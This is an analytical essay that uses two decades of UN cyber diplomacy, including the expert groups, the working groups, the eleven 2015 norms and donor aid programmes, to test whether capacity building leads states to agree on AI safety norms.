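# Does Capacity Building Produce International Agreement on AI Safety Norms? Evidence from Two Decades of UN Cyber Diplomacy

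## What capacity building is supposed to do for agreement, and how to test it

Governments and UN officials often argue that helping less-resourced states build technical skill in artificial intelligence (AI) will lead to shared international rules on AI safety. On this view, a state that can test AI models and staff a regulator will be more willing to accept common rules than one that can do neither. *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026*, a September conference in New York organised by the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, had the heading "Shaping A Global AI Future Through Science, Policy, and Capacity".

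AI diplomacy is too young to show whether the argument holds. Cybersecurity offers the best available test, because governments have made much the same argument there for some fifteen years and have left a record to check it against. UN experts called capacity building vital to global cybersecurity in 2010. Since then, states have held talks on how they should behave in cyberspace, alongside aid projects that train police, diplomats and technical emergency teams. The talks produced agreed reports, votes and thousands of statements, and donors list many of their projects in a public database. The politics are also similar, in that a handful of states hold most of the expertise and most of the proposed rules are voluntary. The comparison is imperfect because cyber norms mainly concern what governments do to one another, while much of AI safety depends on what private companies build.

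### Capacity building, norms and consensus

Capacity building means helping a state become able to do something itself. The help may be money, training, equipment, advice or staff, and it may support technical, legal or diplomatic work. UN negotiators use the term in this broad sense. In *Capacity-building*, a chapter of a study by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Makumane and Martynova (2026) describe it as strengthening a state's ability both to prepare for and respond to malicious activity and to take a meaningful part in international discussions.

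In practice, technical projects outnumber diplomatic ones. Urbanovics (2026), in *Cyber Capacity-Building as a Geopolitical Tool*, counted 1,026 projects in the Cybil Portal, a database to which donors and other organisations report voluntarily. Of these, 304 concerned national teams that respond to computer security incidents. Only 105 concerned norms, diplomacy or confidence-building measures, such as exchanging emergency contacts to lower the risk of misunderstanding between states. So roughly one project in ten deals directly with the matters that diplomats negotiate, and any help the others give to reaching agreement is indirect.

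In a 2017 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, the political scientist Martha Finnemore uses a standard definition of a norm as "a collective expectation for the proper behavior of actors with a given identity". A norm exists only once the relevant group holds the expectation and recognises whom it covers, so a government cannot create one just by announcing a rule. The eleven UN cyber norms are voluntary and not legally binding. Under one of them, states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure.

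Consensus means that states adopt a text without a vote because none of them objects. They don't have to be enthusiastic about the text or interpret it the same way. For instance, UN members agreed that capacity building should be "politically neutral", and later found that they understood the phrase differently. Makumane and Martynova report that members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large grouping of mostly developing states, took it to mean that a UN text should not name particular outside organisations, since that would favour some over others. Australia and the European Union did not think that naming programmes that worked was partial.

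### The UN bodies

A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) is a panel with members from 15 to 25 states that tries to write a report by consensus. Six GGEs worked on cybersecurity between 2004 and 2021, and four agreed on a substantive report, in 2010, 2013, 2015 and 2021. Each report then went to the General Assembly, where a text written by a few experts can gain the support of all UN members. States later recalled in the UN's *OEWG 2019-2021 final substantive report* that all members had agreed by consensus, in resolution 70/237, to be guided by the 2015 GGE report in their conduct.

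An Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) is open to all UN members, who may attend, speak and, where the group works by consensus, block agreement. The first one on cybersecurity sat from 2019 to 2021, overlapping with the last GGE. The *Journal of Cyber Policy*'s *Editorial introduction vol 6.3* (2021) describes its main achievement as getting all member states to adopt norms that smaller groups had already settled. The second ran from 2021 to 2025 under Ambassador Burhan Gafoor of Singapore. Over 11 sessions, states made 3,210 statements, and the group adopted three annual progress reports and a final report, all by consensus (Dominioni and Persi Paoli 2026, *Introduction* to the UNIDIR study).

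That final report set up the Global Mechanism, the permanent body that took over in 2026. It is a single track with no parallel expert group, and according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*, it reports to the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. (ICT, short for information and communications technologies, is the UN's usual term for cyber.) Its first substantive meeting took place in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026, chaired by Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. One of its thematic groups deals only with capacity building.

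Across these bodies, states developed what they call the framework for responsible state behaviour, which has five parts: a common understanding of threats, the norms, the application of international law, confidence-building measures, and capacity building. Capacity building is therefore part of the agreement as well as a supposed cause of it, and the two are easy to confuse. When a UN report gains several paragraphs on aid, states have agreed about aid but may be no closer to agreeing on how to behave.

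The aims that states wrote into the 2021 OEWG report are also more modest than the argument now made for AI. According to Chatham House, a London think tank, they include adherence to international law and the implementation of norms. Both of these concern existing rules, and neither implies that aid will lead states to accept new ones.

### How help could lead to agreement

One argument is that states are more willing to accept norms they can comply with. A government that cannot detect an attack from servers on its own soil has good reason not to promise to stop such attacks. Once it has a trained response team and a working cybercrime law, it can make that promise with less risk of breaking it. The 2015 GGE made part of this argument when it wrote that developing countries might be unable to implement norms "until they acquire adequate capacity". Calderaro's *Cyber Accountability Building*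 adds that states need capacity both to negotiate the rules and to comply with them.

States risk little by making voluntary promises, so they can make them before they are able to keep them. UN members accepted the 2015 report as a guide even though, by the experts' own account, many of them lacked the capacity to implement it and would have to build it later. The compliance argument should apply more strongly to a treaty, or to a norm that other states actually monitor, than to a non-binding declaration.

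Capacity building can also change what a government thinks it wants. Some delegations at the second OEWG were frank about their starting point; the Philippines, for example, spoke of an "infancy stage". Many states accepted that a country unable to set out its own legal position has little influence over rules that will later apply to it, and they asked for training in international law and help drafting national position papers. A ministry that learns how attackers pass through poorly defended networks may realize that a common rule would serve its interests. Donors have a similar interest, because a poorly protected country puts everyone connected to it at risk. But a better-informed ministry may just as easily find that its interests differ from the donor's.

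Capacity building can also spread norms through professional contact. Finnemore points to the United States Telecommunications Training Institute, which trains regulators and officials from around the world. It spreads norms through participants' sense of how a competent professional behaves, without any law or threat. If norms spread this way, long contact should work better than a two-day workshop, and *International Cyber Capacity Building* (Collett and Barmpaliou, 2021) found donors moving from advisers who fly in and out towards local staff and longer postings. However, the people who take the courses are often not the ones who negotiate. A technician who learns good habits for handling incidents does not write instructions for the delegation in New York. Schemes that sponsor diplomats, such as the Women in Cyber Fellowship, come closer to reaching the people who do.

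Finally, aid may buy goodwill or votes without changing the recipient's mind. Researchers on foreign aid have long studied this exchange in other parts of the UN's work. The bargain can be tacit, or a donor can make it explicit by giving money only to states that accept a rule. Such conditions provoke resistance. When delegations at the second OEWG discussed a UN fund for capacity building, some proposals would have tied access to the use of a norms checklist or to the implementation of agreed norms. Other states replied that UN members had ruled out this kind of condition, and states agreed only to "continue discussions" on the fund. Agreement bought this way would also be fragile, because the recipient would have no reason to stick to it once the payments stopped.

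### How help could fail or backfire

Anyone who expects capacity building to produce agreement should also expect some disagreement, because a delegation that learns to negotiate also learns to disagree. In Calderaro's view, active participation from all regions keeps a UN forum from becoming an instrument of a few dominant states. If that is right, newly capable delegations should arrive with demands of their own. At the second OEWG, developing countries in the African Group and the Non-Aligned Movement pressed for a UN-run fund and a central UN portal, while the traditional donors warned of duplication and cost. Training did not necessarily produce those demands, which echo much older disputes between North and South over who controls aid.

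Rival donors may also teach different norms. Homburger (2019), in *The Necessity and Pitfall of Cybersecurity Capacity Building for Norm Development*, argues that capacity building is necessary because many states could not adhere to the norms under discussion without it. But donors can also use it to advance their own geopolitical interests in recipient states. Homburger warns that this may lead to several sets of norms, or to one set that different groups of states understand differently. Finnemore's examples illustrate how far apart such groups can be. The Freedom Online Coalition supports free expression on the internet, whereas the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose members include China and Russia, promotes norms that limit subversive political speech. If each group trains its own partners well, every project can meet its targets even as general agreement becomes less likely.

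Some governments share this suspicion. China, Venezuela and Nicaragua told the second OEWG that aid could create dependencies for donors to exploit, and Russia objected that companies and the states behind them might use private money to press recipients on policy. These governments are parties to the rivalry and have an interest in discrediting Western programmes, but they describe the same mechanism as Homburger, and it applies to their own aid too.

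The most basic objection is that help may go to the wrong states. Under consensus, a single state can block agreement, and the states most able to sustain an objection do not need training. The *Journal of Cyber Policy* editorial traced part of the difficulty to geopolitical tension and ideological differences among the countries that have driven the UN talks since the late 1990s. Even on capacity building, Russia spoke more often than any other delegation in the second OEWG, with 20 interventions. Training a hundred smaller delegations does not remove an objection from Moscow or Washington. It might add some pressure by making isolation more embarrassing, but a great power can usually withstand that. Capacity building can matter more where the General Assembly votes, because the outcome then depends on how many states support a proposal.

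### Five outcomes that people run together

"Agreement" can mean several things, and a programme may change one without changing the others. Separating five outcomes makes the cybersecurity and AI cases easier to compare.

| Outcome | What would have to change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Whether a state attends, speaks or submits proposals | Tonga spoke on capacity building at the OEWG session of March 2025 |
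| Stated position | What a state says it wants | Nigeria, for the African Group, argued in July 2025 that a UN fund was essential |
| Agreed text | The words that states adopt together | The OEWG's 2024 progress report included a UN portal for capacity building but did not create a fund |
| Vote or signature | A state's formal choice on a resolution or treaty | A government signs the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on cybercrime |
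| Conduct | What a state does afterwards | A government shuts down servers on its territory that attackers are using against a hospital abroad |

States do not reach these outcomes in a fixed order. Finnemore recalls that Saudi Arabia is a party to the UN convention against discrimination towards women, but observers could infer little about its conduct from its signature. Conversely, some states follow a norm without ever speaking about it at the UN.

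Conduct should be measured separately from capacity. A new incident response team is capacity that the donor paid for, and counting it as norm-abiding behaviour would make it true by definition that capacity building produces such behaviour. The test should measure what the government does with the team, such as whether it answers a neighbour's request for help or acts on a warning about an attack from its own networks.

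Each way that capacity building might lead to agreement should produce different evidence. If aid works through compliance, recipients should sign binding instruments and later change their conduct. If it works by improving understanding, governments should change their stated positions and be able to explain why. Professional contact could improve conduct among technical agencies without changing votes. If aid buys goodwill, votes would shift towards the donor but little else would change.

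### Why cause and effect are hard to separate

Donors of cyber aid tend to choose states that matter to them or already agree with them. Urbanovics found that European Union projects cluster in Europe and its eastern neighbourhood, with 45 there against 16 in sub-Saharan Africa. Of 74 projects led by the United States, 27 were in Europe and 26 in South Asia. The 52 UN projects leaned towards sub-Saharan Africa, with 22. Urbanovics mapped these networks and did not try to measure their effects, but the way donors choose partners can mislead analysts who simply compare recipients with other states. A state on the EU's border that hopes to join the Union will probably side with it on cyber norms with or without a training course, so these analysts would credit the course with an alignment that was there before. The opposite error can occur when a donor deliberately courts doubtful states, because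 its aid then looks useless if those states remain less friendly than the rest.

A second problem is that cyber aid and participation in the UN talks grew over much the same period, which makes the effect of aid hard to isolate. Cyber aid began on a small scale in the 1990s and 2000s, and Collett and Barmpaliou estimated at least 250 projects a year by 2021. Statements in the first OEWG came mostly from a limited number of European and North American countries, with notable contributions from China and Iran, and Calderaro sees a more even spread in the second. Capacity building may explain some of that change. But more states would have spoken after 2019 even without aid, because an OEWG is open to all 193 UN members, whereas a GGE was limited to 25 states at most. The second OEWG also sat for five years, which gave delegations time to learn by attending, and cyberattacks became a more pressing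 worry for nearly everyone.

Researchers also lack a clean comparison group of states that received no help, because almost all countries have been involved in at least one project, according to Collett and Barmpaliou. They have to compare states that received more help with states that received less, using a database with voluntary entries and no common definition of a project. Even the line between donor and recipient is unclear. Thailand hosts a regional training centre that it runs with Japan, and told the OEWG that it had itself gained "immensely" from programmes on international law. Montenegro hosts a centre for the Western Balkans and benefits from European Commission projects.

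Collett (2021), in *Understanding cybersecurity capacity building and its relationship to norms and confidence building*, raises the deeper problem that influence runs in both directions. Collett holds that capacity building supports norms and confidence-building measures, is itself an instance of them, and benefits from norms of its own. A state that helps another protect its hospitals is already behaving as the UN framework recommends. The principles that states agreed in 2021 for capacity building, including transparency and respect for sovereignty, are norms about how to give and receive aid.

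Once a norm exists, states ask for help to meet it. Colombia and Singapore wanted lists of the capacities that each of the eleven norms requires, and Kuwait proposed a digital tool for tracking implementation. Aid and agreement could therefore rise together because agreement creates demand for aid, which makes it harder to tell whether aid causes agreement. Checking which came first helps only partly, because governments sometimes receive aid to prepare for a commitment they have already decided to make.

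Agreed texts are a poor measure of shared belief because states can accept the same words and mean different things by them. The chair of the second OEWG made use of this by bringing proposals forward in small steps, and states endorsed the UN portal without deciding whether it would centralise aid or merely link existing programmes. This was sensible diplomacy and kept the talks going through bad years, but it means that the number of agreed paragraphs overstates how much states agree. A text can also reach consensus because content has been removed, which a researcher who recorded only whether states reached consensus would miss. Global Partners Digital (2025), a civil society organisation, reported that the chair removed language on the applicability of international law from the final July 2025 report, although states had accepted it in earlier texts.

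Statements have a similar flaw. Makumane and Martynova found that between 68 and 76 percent of interventions on the OEWG's other agenda items mentioned capacity building. A delegation that speaks more often about norms may therefore be asking for help with them. Such requests are legitimate in a negotiation, but they are weak evidence that the delegation has changed its view of how states should behave.

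### What would support the claim, and what would count against it

The claim gains support if a government that was silent on or opposed to a contested rule receives assistance, then changes its position, and then votes, signs or acts accordingly. States that received more help should move further than states that started out similar and received less. They should also move more on the subject of the training than on unrelated UN business, where movement would suggest a general drift towards the donor. The evidence would be stronger still if officials could identify the legal advice or the exercise that changed their minds, and if the change outlasted the project.

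Capacity building produces international agreement only if states with different donors converge, or if undecided states at least join a common position that the main rivals can also accept. If a state trained by the EU adopts the EU's view and a state trained by Russia adopts Russia's, both donors can report success even though the two recipients are further apart than before.

Several patterns would count against the claim. States might have agreed on the norms before much of the aid arrived, or votes might follow long-standing blocs regardless of how much donors spend. Negotiations might also stall over objections from governments that neither receive nor want aid. Any one of these could have a local explanation, but if they recur across many cases, the claim is doubtful, at least for norms that powerful states contest.

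A likely intermediate result is that more delegations attend and speak well, but positions and texts change little. Supporters of capacity building could fairly call that a success, since rules are more legitimate when the states they cover helped write them. But it would be weak evidence that technical help leads states to accept common rules.

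## The eleven cyber norms of 2015: agreement among a few experts

The eleven norms that UN members now reaffirm at almost every cyber meeting came from a GGE of 20 states that finished its work in June 2015. They make a good first case because many later aid programmes set out to spread them. If capacity building helped produce the norms, it should have come before the agreement and reached the governments that had to change their positions.

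### From a failed start to the 2015 report

Russia opened the UN discussion in 1998 and wanted a legal regime to ban "information weapons". In *Parabasis*, a history of the talks, Tikk and Kerttunen (2023) conclude that Russia hoped to offset the American lead in military technology and to keep control of information at home. The United States replied that it was too early for overarching principles, and the United Kingdom said that the law of armed conflict already covered such weapons. Both also suspected Russia of wanting government control over the flow of information.

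The first GGE inherited this quarrel. It met in 2004 and 2005 with experts from 15 states and a Russian chair, Andrey Krutskikh, and ended without a report. The Secretary-General attributed this to "the complexity of the issues involved" in the official record, *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information* (United Nations, 2005). In *UN Norms*, a 2026 commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, James Lewis, a consultant to the next three groups, blames American opposition. The experts had also debated whether to discuss the content of information or only the infrastructure that carries it, according to the *Information Security Fact Sheet* from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. Mali and Jordan had seats in the group, but none of these accounts attributes the failure to inexperienced members.

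The second group, again with 15 states, met in 2009 and 2010, after politically motivated cyberattacks on Estonia and Georgia had made the threat harder to dismiss. It agreed on a short report that recommended further talks on norms, confidence-building measures, and support for capacity building in less developed countries. Capacity building entered UN cyber diplomacy with this report, and Lewis recalls that South Africa's expert insisted on including it. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2010) justified it as a way to protect developing countries' infrastructure and narrow the gap in security, but did not suggest that it would make any government more willing to accept rules.

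A third group of 15 states made the legal breakthrough in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2013), agreeing that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to what states do in cyberspace. Russia gave way to the American and British view that existing law was enough without a new treaty. In return, the experts affirmed state sovereignty over infrastructure, left room for additional norms and took note of a draft code of conduct from China, Russia and two Central Asian states. Tikk and Kerttunen call the result a point of balance that settled little, and they think Russia's underlying position had hardly changed. Still, Russia is a major cyber power, and its concession was probably the most important of the whole series.

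The fourth group, which met from July 2014 to June 2015, had 20 members and a Brazilian chair. Its experts put international law and voluntary norms in separate sections of their report. This made agreement easier because they could recommend a duty as a norm even when they could not agree that it was legally binding, as with a state's duty to stop attacks from its own territory. Developing countries took an active part, with Katherine Getao of Kenya and Ausaf Ali of Pakistan among the five experts who led discussions on the draft.

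### What the norms ask of a state

The table follows the lettering in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). The experts did not sort the norms by what they require, so the last column is a judgement.

| Norm | What a state should do | What it mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Cooperate on measures that make the use of ICTs more stable and secure | Diplomats and some technical staff |
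| (b) | Consider all relevant information about an incident, including how hard it is to identify the source | Caution, and ideally investigators |
| (c) | Not knowingly allow its territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts | Will, and the means to stop an attack it knows about |
| (d) | Consider how best to share information and prosecute criminal and terrorist use | Police, prosecutors and suitable laws |
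| (e) | Respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression | Mostly will |
| (f) | Not damage critical infrastructure or impair its use, contrary to international law | Will |
| (g) | Protect its own critical infrastructure | Technical capacity |
| (h) | Respond to appropriate requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack | A working response team |
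| (i) | Take reasonable steps to secure supply chains and prevent the spread of malicious tools | Technical capacity and regulation |
| (j) | Encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share remedies | A technical agency and clear rules |
| (k) | Not harm other states' emergency response teams, or use its own to attack | Will |

Norms (f) and (k) are restraints that a government keeps by not ordering an attack, so even the poorest UN member can comply immediately. Many states also give up very little by agreeing to them. RUSI's commentary estimates that perhaps fifty countries have offensive cyber capabilities, and the others could hardly break these norms if they wanted to. More technical skill would help those states defend themselves, but it would also make it possible for them to break the norms.

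Six norms, (a), (d), (g), (h), (i) and (j), are positive duties, and most of them are hard to carry out without trained people. A government with no response team cannot do much when a neighbour's power company is under attack and asks for help. Norm (c) falls in between because it covers only what a government "knowingly" allows. A government that cannot see what is happening on its networks is excused, but once a victim has reported an attack, the government needs someone who can find the machines involved and shut them down.

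The experts acknowledged this difficulty in paragraph 14, directly after the list, with a caveat about developing countries that implementation "may not immediately be possible". This made capacity a condition of carrying out the norms but not of accepting them, since experts from Egypt, Ghana, Kenya and Pakistan agreed to both the list and the caveat in the same document.

The experts came closest to the stronger claim in their section on assistance, where they wrote that help improves states' capacity "for cooperation and collective action". But the measures they listed there, such as procedures for mutual assistance during incidents and further work on forensics, are practical ways for states to act together on rules they already have.

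### Whether the aid came first

The timing counts against the view that aid produced the norms. The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, a platform for governments and companies to share knowledge about cyber capacity building, began in April 2015. By the end of that month, the fourth GGE had held three of its four sessions. Some aid predated the forum, but most of the growth in projects up to 2021 probably came later. No yearly count of projects exists to confirm this.

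A small amount of aid could still have mattered if it reached the right people, because one well-prepared official can make a difference in a group of 20. It is a reasonable guess that this happened with Kenya or Ghana, but confirming it would require evidence that a particular programme changed what an expert was willing to accept. Lewis, who watched the negotiations as a consultant, explains their results by what the major powers were prepared to discuss. Lewis describes capacity building as a topic on the agenda, but never as a reason anyone changed their mind.

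The prospect of aid may have done more to produce agreement than aid already delivered. South Africa's insistence in 2010 suggests that some developing countries wanted a promise of help in the text, and the promise may have made the rest easier to accept. If so, this was ordinary bargaining rather than skill leading to shared views. But there is no sign that South Africa would have blocked the report without the promise.

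The clearest effect ran from agreement to participation. After the success of 2015, at least 60 countries competed for the 20 open seats in the next group, Tikk and Kerttunen report, and many of them were newcomers. (The other five seats go automatically to the permanent members of the Security Council.)

### The breakdown of 2017

The fifth GGE had 25 members and met from August 2016 to June 2017. The General Assembly had again asked the group how international law applies in cyberspace, and the talks broke down over the draft's proposed answer in paragraph 34, which concerned three bodies of law.

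Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself against an armed attack. The law of countermeasures lets a state respond to another state's unlawful act with otherwise unlawful steps, short of force, to make that state stop. International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, limits how states may fight, for example by requiring them to distinguish between soldiers and civilians.

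In 2015 the experts had avoided naming any of these. They referred to states' "inherent right" to take measures recognised in the Charter, and listed the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction without mentioning the law those principles come from. According to RUSI's commentary, Russia and China objected to including the principles among the norms, but allowed them in the section on international law as long as the text didn't name their origin.

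Two years later the American expert no longer accepted this. In *Explanation of Position*, Markoff (2017) told the group that a report without a clear position on the three subjects would be destabilising. She argued that the law sets out how states may respond to an attack, so affirming it would also restrain the response. She accused those who refused to affirm it of believing that their states could act in cyberspace without limits.

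Cuba objected openly, and CCDCOE's *Back to Square One?*, an analysis from a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, names Russia and China as objectors too. Cuba feared that the text would treat malicious use of computers as equivalent to armed attack and so legitimise cyber war. China read the Charter's ban on force as absolute in cyberspace and thought any mention of self-defence or the laws of war would send the wrong signal. Krutskikh, by now Russia's expert, argued that states needed reliable ways to identify an attacker before they allowed themselves to retaliate. The same analysis notes that he had elsewhere called for treating cyberattacks as armed attacks, which does not fit well with that argument.

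States probably had reasons beyond the ones they gave. Sukumar (2017), in *The UN GGE Failed. Is International Law in Cyberspace Doomed As Well?*, argues that Russia may have feared that the United States would answer a cyber operation with conventional force, and that states building up their cyber forces wanted time to test weapons before accepting limits on them. India, by contrast, might welcome an explicit right of self-defence because of Pakistan. These are guesses about motive, but they explain the positions states took better than differences in expertise do.

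Lack of capacity did play some part in the dispute. Cuba had earlier argued that the "unequal development of states" made uniform rules difficult, and Sukumar thinks some of the reluctance over countermeasures came from a fear that militarily advanced countries would write the rules. That fear makes sense, because a right to countermeasures is most useful to a state that can identify its attacker and strike back. A state that can do neither gains little and may become a target. Training in digital forensics could narrow part of that gap, but it would not change the balance of military power between Cuba and the United States.

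The explanation is weaker still for the main antagonists. China, Russia and the United States had sat on all five groups, and Krutskikh and Markoff had faced each other since 2004. Even close allies with plenty of lawyers disagreed. Tikk and Kerttunen point out that Germany and other EU members accepted a binding duty to prevent harm from their own territory, known as due diligence, while the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Expertise lets a government state its legal position more precisely, which can make disagreement harder to hide.

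The experts had nearly agreed on much else, including capacity building. Karsten Geier, the German chair, described "significant convergence" on threats, norms, confidence-building and capacity building in the United Nations' *First Committee 19th meeting* (2017). Sukumar adds that the group had agreed on the meaning of "knowingly" in norm (c) and on steps against the spread of malicious tools. Geier sought a compromise for weeks after the last session. An overwhelming majority of the experts could work with the terms he suggested, but not all could, so the shared text on capacity building was lost with the rest.

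In 2018 the United States and Russia sponsored rival resolutions that set up two parallel groups. The legal dispute has outlasted both groups, even as cyber aid grew a great deal. Digital Watch reports that states still have no consensus on whether a cyberattack can count as an armed attack under Article 51, and that the final report of the second Open-Ended Working Group, in 2025, does not mention humanitarian law.

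### How far other states had agreed

Supporters of capacity building have a good reply to the argument from timing: the 20 experts only began an agreement in 2015. The General Assembly endorsed their report without a vote (Kastelic, 2026, *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*), which required only that nobody object. Most members still had to accept the norms as their own, and aid could help with that.

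The membership lists support this reply. Only 30 states sat on any of the first four groups, so more than 160 UN members received the norms as a finished text. The 30 were not a random sample. *OEWG and Cybersecurity Negotiations at the United Nations* (Gavrilovic, Grottola and colleagues, 2025) reports that the UN fills the seats based on geographical and political balance, but also on a state's demonstrated interest in the subject. Still, many of the "experts" were senior officials who made policy at home, so the agreement was more than a private understanding among specialists.

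States' later behaviour also suggests that the agreement was thin. Carnegie Endowment (2021) described a group of mostly developing "swing states" as largely non-committal in the debates over cyber norms. Its examples were India, Indonesia and South Africa, which had each sat on at least two of the expert groups. Ignorance of the norms, or of the talks that led to them, is therefore unlikely to explain their reserve. They may have chosen to stay out of a quarrel between larger powers.

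Few states explicitly oppose the eleven norms. Kastelic found none on record against them in the second working group, although Cuba and Iran questioned their legitimacy and Russia and Nicaragua questioned their effectiveness. So although capacity building did not produce the norms, it may have helped other states understand them, take a position on them and put them into practice.

### Whether capable states have kept the norms

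The states with the most capacity do not appear to have the best record of complying with the norms, which suggests that lack of capacity is not the main obstacle, at least to observing the restraints. Much of the evidence is expert judgement, however, and no agreed body verifies compliance. In the RUSI commentary, Lewis writes that states often breach the norms, that violations of sovereignty in cyberspace are routine, and that no major power is willing to give up offensive cyber operations. Two years after the norms were agreed, Geier reported that members of the fifth group saw malicious use by states and others "continuing unabated".

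It is harder to say which of these operations broke a norm. States kept espionage out of the negotiations, so stealing another government's secrets does not in itself breach the eleven norms. Norm (f) covers only activity that damages or impairs critical infrastructure, and malware that lies dormant in a power grid arguably does neither until someone activates it. Lewis proposes a new norm against placing such malware in peacetime. Norm (f) also covers only acts that violate a state's obligations under international law, and the major powers disagree about what those obligations are. The 2017 dispute therefore weakens this norm, the best known of the eleven, as well as the legal text that failed.

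A separate pledge from 2015 is a clearer test of whether states were willing to keep their commitments, because China and the United States, which made it, both had ample technical skill. They promised not to steal trade secrets by cyber means to benefit their own companies, and the G20, a group of major economies, endorsed the principle. By Lewis's account the pledge collapsed within months, when Chinese state and private entities resumed commercial espionage and the United States did not object. The two governments agreed that national security could justify spying on companies, but China applied this to purely commercial technology that would strengthen its industrial base. The Chinese government was also unable or reluctant to control theft by private Chinese hackers. Its failure to control them may partly reflect a lack of capacity, but not a kind that a donor could provide.

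Lewis contrasts this with the Missile Technology Control Regime, a non-binding arrangement among states to limit the spread of missiles. Its members have rarely broken its rules, because they shared a view of the danger and could check on one another through intelligence. The cyber powers also have intelligence services, but they do not agree that their own operations are the danger.

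## Cyber aid and General Assembly votes, 2018 to 2025

After the expert talks collapsed in 2017, the United States and Russia took their dispute to the General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote. Governments that had never sat on an expert group could now help decide how the UN would handle cyber norms. Most of the undecided governments were receiving cyber aid, chiefly from Western donors. If aid leads governments to adopt a donor's view of the rules, these votes are a natural place to look for the effect.

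### Who pays, and for what

Governments, development banks, foundations and companies fund cyber aid. *Between Ambition and Pragmatism* (Barmpaliou and Pawlak, 2025) traces the main programmes, most of which began after 2010.

| Funder | Main channels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | External aid budgets, with money set aside for cyber since 2013 | A training centre for Latin America and the Caribbean, in the Dominican Republic |
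| United States | State Department programmes on cybercrime (2004) and cybersecurity (2014), and the aid agency USAID | The Digital Connectivity and Cybersecurity Partnership (2018) |
| United Kingdom | The national cyber programme from 2012, later also conflict and development funds | The Digital Access Programme |
| Canada | The foreign ministry's assistance funds | The Women in Cyber Fellowship, with other donors |
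| Japan | Its development agency and a joint fund with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) | A training centre in Bangkok (2018) |
| Singapore | The ASEAN Cyber Capacity Programme (2016) | A regional research and training centre (2019) |
| World Bank | Loans, and grants from a trust fund set up in 2021 | Country programmes that Estonia, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands pay for through the fund |
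| Global Forum on Cyber Expertise | Coordination and shared knowledge, with Dutch money for its secretariat | Training modules for African Union members, with a grant from the Gates Foundation |

Government donors mostly give grants and technical assistance. The money pays for advice on national strategies and laws, fellowships and study trips, incident response teams, and police units that investigate computer crime. Barmpaliou and Pawlak think this kind of help is limited in how far it can spread and how long its results last, and would like donors to include more cyber work in ordinary development finance.

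Development banks have moved in that direction since about 2015. In 2018 the Inter-American Development Bank approved its first loan solely for cybersecurity, to help Uruguay prevent, detect and respond to attacks. A loan is less likely than a grant to work as a diplomatic favour, since the borrower must repay it. Companies also fund training and toolkits, partly out of social responsibility and partly to find skilled staff, influence regulation and stay on good terms with governments.

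### Why there is no reliable total

Nobody can say with confidence how much the world spends on cyber aid. The Cybil Portal lists projects but not their budgets. *Drivers for International Cyber Capacity Building Investments* (van Tienhoven, 2021), a master's thesis by a staff member of the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, found the United Kingdom listed as a donor in 211 activities, Australia in 84, the Netherlands in 25 and Canada in 14. These counts show which donors are active but are a poor measure of spending, because a short workshop and a programme lasting several years each count once.

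Adding up the donors' own accounts would not solve the problem. Within one government, the foreign ministry, the development agency, the cybersecurity authority and the police may all pay for projects from different budgets. South Korea gives money to the World Bank, which then spends it in recipient countries, so anyone counting carelessly would include it twice. When a bank lends for a digital tax system and part of the loan goes on securing it, someone has to decide how much of the loan was cyber aid. Some recipients also prefer not to publish their projects.

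Cybil also contains few projects with Chinese funding, and van Tienhoven left out donors that favour state control of the internet because their aid is much harder to trace. Any study that relies on the database is therefore largely a study of Western aid. A recipient with two Western projects and ten unlisted Chinese ones would appear to have received little help.

The same gaps make it difficult to measure the damage done in 2025, when the US government ended much of its foreign aid and closed USAID. The agency had co-chaired the Digital Connectivity and Cybersecurity Partnership with the State Department and supported digital projects of its own. But several American cyber programmes ran through the State Department, including a fund for cyber and digital aid that Congress created in December 2023, so closing USAID did not automatically end them.

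Recipients were probably not equally exposed to decisions in Washington. Most of the undecided states with many projects had at least three or four donors, which could soften the loss of one. The Pacific islands had less to lose because they got nearly all their help from Australia. A country that relied on an American adviser to run its response team would be worse off, whatever the global total of aid.

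### What makes a state capable

Cyber aid can lead to agreement through capacity only if it raises capacity. Calderaro and Craig (2020), in *Transnational Governance of Cybersecurity*, studied why some states have much more cyber capacity than others. They measured capacity with the 2014 and 2017 editions of an index from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and a third index from an Estonian think tank. Countries score higher on these indices for having things such as cybercrime laws, response teams, national strategies and training, but the indices do not measure how well a country withstands an attack.

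Calderaro and Craig ran a separate regression for each index, with 142 countries in two of them and 114 in the third. A regression estimates how closely each factor goes with the outcome when the others are held constant. They included eleven factors:

- international rivals and past cyber incidents
- democracy and civil war
- membership of international organisations and status as a major or regional power
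- income per person, exports of computing services and scientific output
- broadband and mobile subscriptions

Together, these explained between 62 and 73 percent of the variation in scores.

Scientific output, measured as journal articles per million people, was the only factor that predicted capacity on all three indices. Each one-unit increase in its logarithm was associated with a 0.046-point higher score on the 2014 index, which runs from 0 to 1. Developed countries published an average of 1,127 articles per million people, compared with 11 in the least developed countries. If the logarithm is natural, this gap corresponds to about 0.2 points on the index. The actual difference in scores between the two groups was roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points.

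Rivalry with other states had no significant effect on any index, and neither did income once the regression accounted for scientific output. Calderaro and Craig suspect that wealth still matters because it pays for science. Their finding on rivalry conflicts with a 2019 study by Makridis and Smeets, who found that a state's threat environment best explained its readiness. Calderaro and Craig reply that the study used population, raw materials and military strength, which are poor measures of the threats a state faces.

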